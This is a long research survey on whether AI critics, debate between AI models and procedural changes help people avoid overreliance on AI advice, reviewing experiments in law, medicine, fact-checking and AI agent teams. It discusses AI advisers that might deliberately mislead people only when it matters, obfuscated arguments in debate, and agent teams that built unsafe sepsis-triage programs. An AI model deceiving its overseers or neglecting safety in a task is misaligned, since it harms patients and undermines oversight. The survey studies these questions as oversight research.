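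A critic can also examine the person's reasoning instead of another AI's. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, gave 21 people an investment task in which an AI either recommended funds or commented on a plan that the person had written first. The comments led to slightly better outcomes but took more mental effort, and the recommendations gave people more new ideas. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred. With so few participants, the difference in outcomes is only suggestive. An advantage of this kind of critic is that people must form their own view before seeing the AI's.

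### Recent work in law, medicine and fact-checking

Some recent work in law and medicine studies similar kinds of AI assistance but doesn't test a critic. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked legal requirements one by one with an AI's recommendation for each. They caught most of the AI's mistakes and generally did better than people or the AI alone. The study measured human decisions, but no second AI criticised the recommendations. A critic has less to add if people can already catch most errors in a task like this one.

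*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a medical AI that lays out its premises so that a physician can challenge them. The AI might warn of a drug interaction, then withdraw the warning when the physician explains that the patient's genetic profile reduces the risk. This is a position paper and offers no evidence about doctors' decisions.

Fact-checking provides better evidence, but the AI involved was more like an interpreter than a critic. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways for an AI to help people check facts, using cases in which the AI had low confidence in its verdict. The forms of help that led people to over-rely on the AI helped most when it was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so they did not improve overall accuracy. Showing people only the evidence the AI had found, alongside search results, worked better. When the AI's hidden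 verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, but the difference was not significant.

This is close to what supporters of interpreters hope for, since people benefited from the AI's good work without suffering from its mistakes. But the AI still chose which evidence to show, so a one-sided selection could mislead people even without a verdict. The result also comes from cases that were hard for the AI, and withholding a verdict would do more harm in cases where the AI was nearly always right.

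A related experiment was less encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence and was right only 46 times. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right, but by an insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. For other participants, the researchers broke each question into smaller ones to answer and didn't show the AI's answers. These participants showed no sign of overreliance, but on the questions the AI got right they scored 25.1 points lower than people who saw its two answers, and about 8 points below the baseline.

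## The case for showing arguments on both sides

A critic attacks one answer without having to defend another. In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge decides between them. This might reduce overreliance because people who hear only one fluent case have to think of the objections themselves, and often don't. The opposing AI wins by persuading the judge, so it has a reason to point out the weakest step in that case.

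Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, often assigned to it at random, and the judge may question it. In the more recent experiments with AI debaters, people have mostly judged more accurately after debate than after consultancy. This result doesn't show whether people would judge more accurately with debate than by accepting the advice of an AI that is usually right.

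### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two AIs see the question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. The AI that the judge decides gave the most true and useful information wins, and the other loses.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs advising a judge on where to go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each AI raises the point it expects to weaken the other's case most, rather than listing every relevant factor, such as the beaches or the price of flights. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument, and the judge has to assess only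 the point where it ends.

The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy for both AIs is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say experiments are needed to test whether the assumption holds in any particular setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives a theoretical argument that debate could be very powerful. Suppose one AI states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The first AI then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. More generally, with perfect play on both sides, a judge with limited time can settle any question in the class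 PSPACE, which covers everything a computer could work out with limited memory, however long it took. A judge who can only check one AI's proposed solutions is limited to the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

In a small test with no people involved, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two AIs that could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. The AI arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading pixels but could not make any up.

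Using debate to help someone make a decision goes beyond the original proposal. Irving and colleagues proposed using debate during training, after which the AI could answer without a debate. They also let both AIs choose what to argue for, and agree with each other, so that neither had to lie. Most later experiments assign the sides, so one AI always argues for something false.

### When a lie is hard to refute

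Irving and colleagues list several ways the assumption could fail. People tend to accept an argument whose conclusion they already believe, so a judge may still believe a lie that fits their opinion after hearing a good rebuttal. A debate may also depend on concepts the judge does not understand.

They also worry that a debate narrows to one piece of evidence, while many judgments, including medical diagnoses, combine several. A diagnosis may rest on six weak signs, each of which an opponent can correctly call inconclusive. The debater defending the diagnosis could state its confidence in each sign, leaving only overconfident claims open to attack, but people find arguments about probability hard to judge.

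Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a further problem, the *obfuscated argument*, which contains a false step that the opponent can locate only by guessing. In the prime-number example, the opponent may be sure the total is wrong without knowing which half contains the error. The opponent then cannot lead the judge to the mistake, even though the judge could check it.

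### Experiments with a hidden text

The first experiments with people found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one convincing argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the full text were no more accurate with these arguments than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by most of the same researchers, added a round of counter-arguments and again found no improvement.

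*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result with longer debates and skilled debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they could not read. The debaters could read it and reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop. The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (*p* = 0.04).

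The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helped. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong side. An opponent could have quoted it. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers. Judges were more accurate when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), perhaps because they noticed it was lying.

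*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar task with stronger AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. They were also more likely to be right when they were more confident. In one version of the debate, discarding answers given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

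The study also tested what happens as an adviser becomes more persuasive. The adviser, an AI model, wrote several versions of its argument and used the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. Judges who heard from a single adviser became less accurate as it became more persuasive, because the selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. In debates, greater persuasiveness made judges more accurate. This is probably the best argument for debate as a long-term remedy, since AI advisers are likely to become more persuasive. But the judges in this part of the study were AI models, so we don't know whether people would respond the same way.

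Khan and colleagues expect their results to depend on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not check it. But verification shows only that the quoted words are in the text. The physicians who used CORA saw real passages and often took them to support a wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent can at least quote surrounding text that the first debater left out.

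Debate's benefit may come more from showing both sides than from the rebuttals. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with "double consultancy", in which an AI judge reads two separate one-sided cases. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time after one case, 82.2% after two separate cases and 82.5% after a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. The second case accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage over a single case on the easier questions, and more than half of it on the harder ones. If people behave similarly, a tool that sets out the best case for each option might be almost as useful as a full debate, and quicker to read.

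### Judges with beliefs of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, since people are less likely to have prior opinions about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. One such claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They recruited 68 judges, 34 with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each judge said whether a claim was true, went through three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and then answered again. The AIs were all copies of GPT-4o, and they had relevant sources and cited them. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

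| Judges and procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| All judges, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All judges, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges, but only because consultancy made them worse and made sceptics better. For sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance (*p* = 0.2).

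Debate helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning right answers. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Debate did not reliably lead people to correct more of their wrong answers, so it seems to have reduced overreliance without making people much more willing to accept good advice.

The judges' confidence was less impressive, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome (lower is better). Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying "50%" would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and considerably worse after consultancy.

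The most recent study is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026). They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The judges could not look anything up, and the debaters had no tool for verifying quotations. The study collected 507 human judgments in five experiments, but its main result comes from the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again.

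The debate judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it (*p* = 0.028). Nineteen of them switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 consultancy judges, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, and about as many people switched in each direction. Yet their confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 among the debate judges.

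The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. The debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group, and the two groups' final scores differ by only about nine points. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing the question with other people or with AI models. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, and neither gain was statistically significant on its own. Across all three debate groups (324 people), accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. This gain is smaller, but it is based on more people and is unlikely to be due to chance.

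Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, up from 50.6% on the question they answered before the debate. The 58.4% score was not significantly better than guessing (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). The researchers point out that people asked about the claim they had seen debated scored almost the same. But the groups are so small that a real difference of more than ten points in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

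Debates did little to help AI judges that were weaker than the debaters. Of five commercial models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that may be due to chance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Results were also mixed when the researchers instructed the models to start from true or false beliefs. The commercial models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate, but these results are still a reason for caution about saving people's time by having a weaker AI judge the debate.

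Combining people's votes looks more promising. The researchers retrospectively grouped judges of the same debate into threes and took each group's majority answer. The accuracy of these answers rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other made them more confident but no more accurate.

### Whether debate is better than deferring

Most of these experiments compare debate with a consultant that is wrong half the time, so a person who always follows the consultant will be right only half the time, however knowledgeable the underlying AI is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confirmation Bias* that this design guarantees that deferring is a bad strategy, and cannot show how people behave when they know that an AI is usually right. Debate's advantage over such a consultant therefore does not show that debate is better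 than deferring to a good adviser such as CORA.

The COVID-19 experiment makes it possible to estimate how much this matters, because Rahman and colleagues report the consultancy results separately for right and wrong consultants. Judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when the consultant was wrong. The table below applies those two rates to advisers of different quality. Debate accuracy stays at 70% because one side is always right and the judge does not know which side the AI would have chosen.

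| Adviser's accuracy | Judge hears one adviser | Judge hears a debate | Judge copies the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 70% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% | 90% |

Debate's advantage disappears once the adviser is right about 70% of the time. Over 1,000 cases with a 90% accurate adviser, replacing the single adviser with a debate would gain about 33 right decisions where the adviser was wrong, but lose about 124 where it was right. This would be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did nearly four times as much harm as rejecting right advice. The estimate assumes that people would treat each argument as they did in the experiment. If they knew that the adviser was usually right, they would probably follow it more often, so decisions made with a single adviser would be better on average but worse in the cases where it was wrong.

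The other experiments had similar results. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the five commercial models answered between 85% and 93% of the questions correctly without debate. People would have done far better by copying any of them than by judging a debate between two copies of a stronger model. In the study by Khan and colleagues, an AI that could read the story answered 92.5% of similar questions correctly, compared with 88% for human judges after debate. When the sides are assigned at random, the judge never learns which answer the AI would choose, which is the most useful single piece of information a good AI can provide.

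Defenders of the design reasonably reply that it supplies plenty of the cases where overreliance does harm. If the adviser had been right 90% of the time, only about 45 of the 448 consultancy sessions would have included wrong advice. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that random assignment lets researchers study right and wrong advice equally well. Debate helps a lot in the cases with wrong advice. Judges in the COVID-19 study were right 70% of the time after a debate, and 37% of the time after hearing only a consultant who was wrong.

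Michael and colleagues defend consultancy as a worst case of what can go wrong when developers train models on people's ratings. They acknowledge that a model trained this way may be right more than half the time. Past accuracy is weak evidence that an AI is reliable if it might deliberately mislead people, because it could mislead them only when it matters. For a hospital whose diagnostic AI makes only unintentional mistakes, past accuracy is much better evidence.

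This reply justifies using consultancy to study what happens when advice is wrong, but it doesn't justify treating the overall difference between debate and consultancy as the benefit of introducing debate at work. To measure that benefit, researchers need to compare debate with an adviser that picks its own answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* includes this comparison, with AI judges. It finds that debate beats randomly assigned consultancy on every kind of task. Debate also beats having judges answer the question themselves when the debaters can see a text that the judge can't, but results are mixed otherwise. Recchia and colleagues say that an adviser that chooses its own side is hard to beat reliably, both in that study and in their own work. In their work, people who could chat with an AI and also saw its arguments for both answers scored 73%, while the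 AI alone scored 75%.

Debate looks most useful where the 50% assumption is close to the truth. An AI that is right nine times in ten overall may be right only half the time when its confidence is low. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI was right in fewer than half of its low-confidence cases. Hiding the AI's preferred answer in such cases withholds little useful information and stops people from accepting an answer that is often wrong. A hospital could show its doctors the AI's recommendation in ordinary cases and the best argument for each option when the AI's confidence is low. This would work only if the AI's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy, and it would not help with confident errors.

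## The case that a critic becomes one more system to trust

Someone who cannot tell whether an AI's answer is right may be no better at telling whether a criticism of it is right. If a medical AI recommends an operation and a critic objects that the patient is too frail to survive it, a doctor who could assess that risk might not have needed the critic, while one who can't must now choose between two fluent systems. Believing the critic because critics are usually right is the same kind of reliance as believing the first AI because it is usually right. The doctor has moved their trust to a system that nobody is checking, and adding a second critic to check the first would only move that trust to the second.

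This objection is weak when a person can quickly confirm the criticism, as when a critic flags a citation to a court case that does not exist. It also doesn't show that relying on a critic is a mistake, since moving trust to a more accurate system is an improvement. But if people can't judge what the critic reports, their decisions can be only as good as the critic, and their response to it may make those decisions worse than they would have been without it.

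### Three ways a critic can do harm

In an invented example, an advising AI gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right, and a critic objects to 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones. This critic would be fairly good, since it catches most errors and objects to only one in ten right answers.

People may believe a critic's false alarms. Only 60 of the 150 objections are justified, so someone who accepts every objection fixes 60 answers but makes 90 correct ones wrong, a worse result than ignoring the critic.

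Reviewers may also read the critic's silence as approval. When this critic reports nothing, the answer is wrong in 40 of 850 cases, or about 5%, compared with 10% before the critic's check. Silence is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the answer is right. If a reviewer would have caught half of those 40 errors unaided but no longer looks for them, the critic's silence leads to 20 additional wrong decisions.

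Finally, people may discount all advice once they see two systems disagree. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone would make 200 fewer right decisions by ignoring the AI in every case than by accepting all its answers. Few people would go that far, but even a mild loss of trust leads to more wrong decisions when the advice is usually right.

Warning people about one of these failures can make another worse. For example, a doctor who hears that critics often raise false alarms may start dismissing justified objections too.

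### When a second opinion disagrees

The film-review experiments by Lu and colleagues provide evidence of two of these failures. Second opinions reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. All of these opinions, including those the screen attributed to another AI, came from crowd workers who had judged the same 20 reviews earlier. The advising AI was right on 15 reviews and wrong on five. The three workers who agreed with it most often disagreed, on average, with 2.7 of its right answers and two of its wrong ones, so more than half of their disagreements were false alarms.

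Participants reacted to justified and unjustified objections in almost the same way. In the first experiment, with 428 people, an objection from one of these three workers cut participants' odds of following the AI by about 70% when the AI was right and 68% when it was wrong, compared with seeing no second opinion.

Participants also lost some trust in the recommendations overall. In the second experiment, with 516 people, participants who thought the second opinion came from another AI followed correct recommendations less often, even when the second opinion agreed with the recommendation. In two of the four versions of that experiment, people with second opinions made significantly less accurate decisions than people without them. However, nothing suggested that agreement made people less careful. In the first experiment, people who saw a second opinion endorse a wrong recommendation still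 followed it less often than people who saw no second opinion.

Whether second opinions improve decisions depends on how accurate the advising AI is. In the first experiment, second opinions from the workers who agreed with the AI most made people about 12 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice and 6 points more likely to reject right advice. At those rates, second opinions raise accuracy only if the AI is right less than about two-thirds of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would prevent about 12 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions and cause about 55. Lu and colleagues also suggest that second opinions are more likely to lower accuracy as the AI gets better.

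The results were more encouraging when people had to press a button to see a second opinion. Those who pressed it and got the better second opinions followed wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar people who had no button. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but there were only 31 of them and the difference could be due to chance. Only a little over a third of the people who had the button ever pressed it. Those who did were only slightly more likely to press it when the AI was wrong, and that could also be due to chance. Among everyone who had the button, underreliance rose significantly and overreliance did not fall significantly. Letting people ask for a second opinion is therefore promising, but it depends on their sensing when something is wrong, which they already had trouble doing.

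Defenders of AI critics can reply that these second opinions came without reasons, so participants had no way to tell a good objection from a bad one. Lu and colleagues themselves recommend adding reasons.

The participants also don't seem to have read very carefully. Half of them finished the first experiment in under three minutes, although each of the 20 reviews was nearly 300 words long. Someone skimming like that is likely to use disagreement as a shortcut. A lawyer preparing a brief would presumably take more care, though a radiologist with a long queue of scans might not.

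### When a second system approves

The opposite danger is that a second system endorses a wrong answer and people stop checking it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people verify facts, such as a study's location or recommendations, that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. They recruited 162 people online and gave each 15 answers to check, about 30% of which were wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three passages that a standard search method had matched most closely to the answer. The third saw an explanation written by a language model.

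The first two columns of the results table are calculated from the published averages, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The times cover only correct judgments.

| Help | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 46 |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 33 |
| Model's explanation | 40% | 2% | 25 |

People with the explanation were the fastest, but they missed most of the errors and were as confident in their judgments as everyone else. They trusted the explanation no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. But the explanation, which came from a second system, made them trust the AI that had produced the answers more (5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups). The effect was concentrated in lists and summaries, which take more work to verify than a place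 name.

The explanation also made people much less likely to reject right answers, so overall accuracy differed little between the groups. It was 86% with the article, 83% with the passages and 81% with the explanation, differences that could be due to chance. If the AI were right 90% of the time instead of 70%, and people still caught errors and rejected right answers at the same rates, the explanation group would be the most accurate, at about 92%, compared with 89% for the article and 84% for the passages. But that is barely better than the 90% they would get by accepting every answer, and they would still miss six in ten errors. Explanations like these would be a poor choice where a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary correction.

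The experiment by Irons and colleagues is limited evidence against critics because it did not test a true critic. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it thought the answer was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong anyway, but a critic trained to look for errors would approve fewer wrong answers. The experiment is still useful evidence of what happens when a checker approves a wrong answer, because participants believed that a check had taken place.

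The form of the help also matters. The people who saw the passages, which contained no verdict, caught the most errors. This supports the idea that a second system should point to evidence and leave the judgment to the person. But this group also rejected the most correct answers, perhaps because three passages did not always contain everything needed to confirm a summary. All the participants were lay people working with a small open model, and Irons and colleagues think professional data curators might be less inclined to accept a model's explanations.

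### Researchers looking for errors

The best evidence on experts comes from *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026). They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper, find errors in its code or data, and propose further tests. The organisers used papers with errors they already knew about. Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. In a third group, ChatGPT did the work, and the researchers were supposed to do everything through it without looking at the paper or code themselves.

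| Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| Researchers assisted by ChatGPT | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| Led by ChatGPT | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

A major error was one that could in principle affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in constructing a key variable. ChatGPT-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as unassisted teams (*p* = 0.006). The difference in how many minor errors the two groups found could be due to chance.

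One possible explanation is that teams asked ChatGPT to check the code, heard about no serious problems and stopped looking, but the experiment does not establish this. Among the assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT more tended to find more errors, the opposite of what one would expect if using it made people complacent, though this pattern could be chance. Another possibility is that time spent on prompts left less time for reading code. The unassisted teams that worked in Stata, one of the two statistics programs in the study, found more major errors than any other group, so the size of the gap may depend on the software. False alarms do not seem to have been the problem, since Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that assisted teams reported more of them.

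The objection that participants were lay people doesn't apply here, but the models were old. The events took place between February and November 2024 and used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) has since reported success at the task that the ChatGPT-led teams mostly failed. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) starts from the observation that CORE-Bench, a standard test of whether AI agents can reproduce published results, is now so easy that it no longer distinguishes the best agents from one another.

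That makes the 37% figure out of date, but it doesn't show whether people with a modern AI would find more errors. Reproducing a result mostly means getting the original code to run and give the published numbers, and code that contains a mistake can still do that. In 2024, the assisted teams were already almost as good at reproducing results as the unassisted teams, but they still missed more major errors.

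ChatGPT was also a general assistant with no special training in finding faults. CriticGPT, which had that training, helped contractors write more complete critiques, even though it invented some bugs. The training could explain why the results differ, but nobody has run the reproducibility experiment with a trained critic.

### AI agents that review each other

If people can't reliably judge a critique, AIs could do the reviewing instead. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of AI agents, with no person making the decisions. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were told that it should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance the two goals.

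A single agent gave much more weight to catching sepsis than a team of one manager and eight coders did, even though both ran on the same model. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent Claude models and much smaller with two less capable ones.

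Srinivasan and colleagues tried several kinds of review to bring the teams back to the behaviour of a single agent. They gave each coder a dedicated reviewer, had the coders review each other, or had the manager review everything. In further versions, they told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system and to request changes if they had concerns. None of these worked reliably. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

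The explanation seems to be that no agent in a team was clearly responsible for the result. Agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, and when they did notice that it would miss sick patients, they were less likely to fix it. Statistically, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in a second task, where agents built a news recommender.

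This is only indirect evidence about critics that advise people. The score measures how the agents balanced two goals, not whether reviewers found mistakes. All the agents in a team were copies of one Claude model, so a reviewer may well have made the same judgments as the coder. But something similar could happen in a hospital if the doctor assumes the critic has checked the whole recommendation when it has checked only the drug doses.

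Supporters of AI critics can answer that their proposal already leaves the doctor responsible for the whole decision. That is fair as long as the doctor keeps acting like the person in charge, but a critic might weaken that habit.

### Whether help makes people better judges

The objection is mainly that AI help does not enable people to judge answers they couldn't judge before. Recchia and colleagues tested this with two kinds of help that did not tell people what to conclude. In both experiments, the advising AI was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually, but not always, right.

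In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Before the chat, half also read AI-written arguments for both answers.

People working alone were right 55% of the time. After the chat, they were right 69% of the time without the arguments and 73% with them, a difference that was not significant. The AI was right 75% of the time. The group without the arguments did significantly worse than the AI, and the group with them did no better than it. The arguments did make people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, without a detectable loss on the others.

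Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that last comparison in advance, so it needs confirmation. But the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so even a gain of 16 points on those would raise overall accuracy by only four points. The overall result is therefore consistent with a real benefit too small for an experiment of this size to detect. The arguments also made people's probability estimates a worse guide to the right answer, probably because readers became less confident in an AI that was usually right.

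Recchia and colleagues also looked at how people avoided the AI's mistakes. The AI was wrong on one question for each person, and 72 of the 192 people still got that question right. In 20 of these cases, the AI had actually argued for the right answer during the chat. In 40, people had got it to contradict itself, or had worked out the answer by combining what it told them. This is evidence that some lay people can cross-examine an AI successfully. However, this works only if a wrong AI contradicts itself, and they doubt that it would work on a more advanced model that was consistently mistaken or good at deceiving people.

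The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they gave a probability for every answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also got a list of suggested research questions from GPT-4. For a question about translating "cry" into Lojban, the list suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two candidate words.

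The list did not help people, who were right 74% of the time without it and 73% with it. It made them less confident in GPT-4's right answers but not in its wrong ones. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. In the second wave, when each right answer earned a $15 bonus and people could stop once they felt sure, the list made no difference.

The most worrying result is that after searching online for evidence, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than they had been just after reading it, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the wave with the bonus. Recchia and colleagues think the cause was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. People may have found support for one of GPT-4's claims and taken it as support for the conclusion, much as some physicians did with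 CORA's citations. A quick search may also mislead non-experts on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, whether or not they have seen its answer. The experiment can't rule this out, because everyone in the main comparison saw GPT-4's answer before searching.

A separate group of ten people did the research without AI and were right 73% of the time. Their scores varied widely, and the best two, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Scores in the main groups clustered near GPT-4's own 75%, as one would expect if people were mostly deferring to it. Ten people are far too few to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered the best researchers' scores, but it would be worth testing with more people.

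Defenders of critics can raise several objections to these experiments. The models date from 2023, and most participants had no training in the subjects. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested research questions were likely to be useful, so a better model might have written a better list. More importantly, a list of things to look up doesn't identify any errors, so it isn't a criticism. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and reveal little about the prospects of AI-assisted oversight in general. But they knew of no published experiment with human judges in which any such method had beaten simply consulting a modern AI that chooses its own answer.

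### Knowing the answer already

An earlier experiment had seemed much more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic found that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than people working alone or the model by itself. Participants said that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts had helped, which suggested that lay people could learn to find a model's mistakes.

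Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found a different pattern. On the factual questions, taken from a collection of exam questions called MMLU, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People did best when they sent no messages.

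People probably asked the model more about the questions they found hard, so this doesn't mean that questioning the model caused mistakes. But it does suggest a simpler explanation of the original result, which is that people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. For example, suppose someone knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100, and a model is right on 70% of all the questions, including 70% of those 30. By answering the 30 alone and copying the model on the other 70, this person gets 79 right. That is more than the model's 70, even though the person found no errors by examining the model's reasoning.

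The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The same may be true of a critic if people accept its objections mainly when they recognise the error from their own knowledge.

The simple strategy does not explain everything that Bowman and colleagues found. They also gave people five minutes to answer questions about stories too long to read in that time. People using the model again did better than the model alone, although they could hardly have known the answers in advance, and the number of messages made no difference to their accuracy. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people and the model had complementary skills at this task.

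## The case for changing how people consult the AI

Some researchers think that overreliance comes mainly from how people receive advice. People usually see the AI's answer before they have thought about the case, often with an explanation that makes it look well founded. If this is the cause, a critic only gives people more to read, and it would be better to change the procedure before adding another AI.

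Researchers have tested four changes. People can think about the case before they see the AI's advice. They can answer separately from the AI, and a fixed rule can combine the two answers. The AI can show its evidence without its conclusion. It can also decide the cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to people. None of these changes needs a second AI, although a critic could add something to each.

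### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that explanations fail to prevent overreliance because people rarely study them. Weighing every recommendation takes effort, so people form a general impression of how good the AI is and rely on that instead. An explanation may make the AI seem more competent regardless of its content. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts this habit at the moment of decision. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, pausing before settling on a diagnosis, and requiring doctors to rule out an alternative.

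Buçinca and colleagues recruited 199 people online to look at pictures of meals. For each meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. One group saw the suggestions only if they pressed a button, another had to choose before seeing them and could then revise, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for them to appear.

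People in these three groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestions and reasons immediately, but they still followed some when they would have done better without the AI. They overrelied least with the designs they found hardest and liked and trusted least. The forcing functions also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

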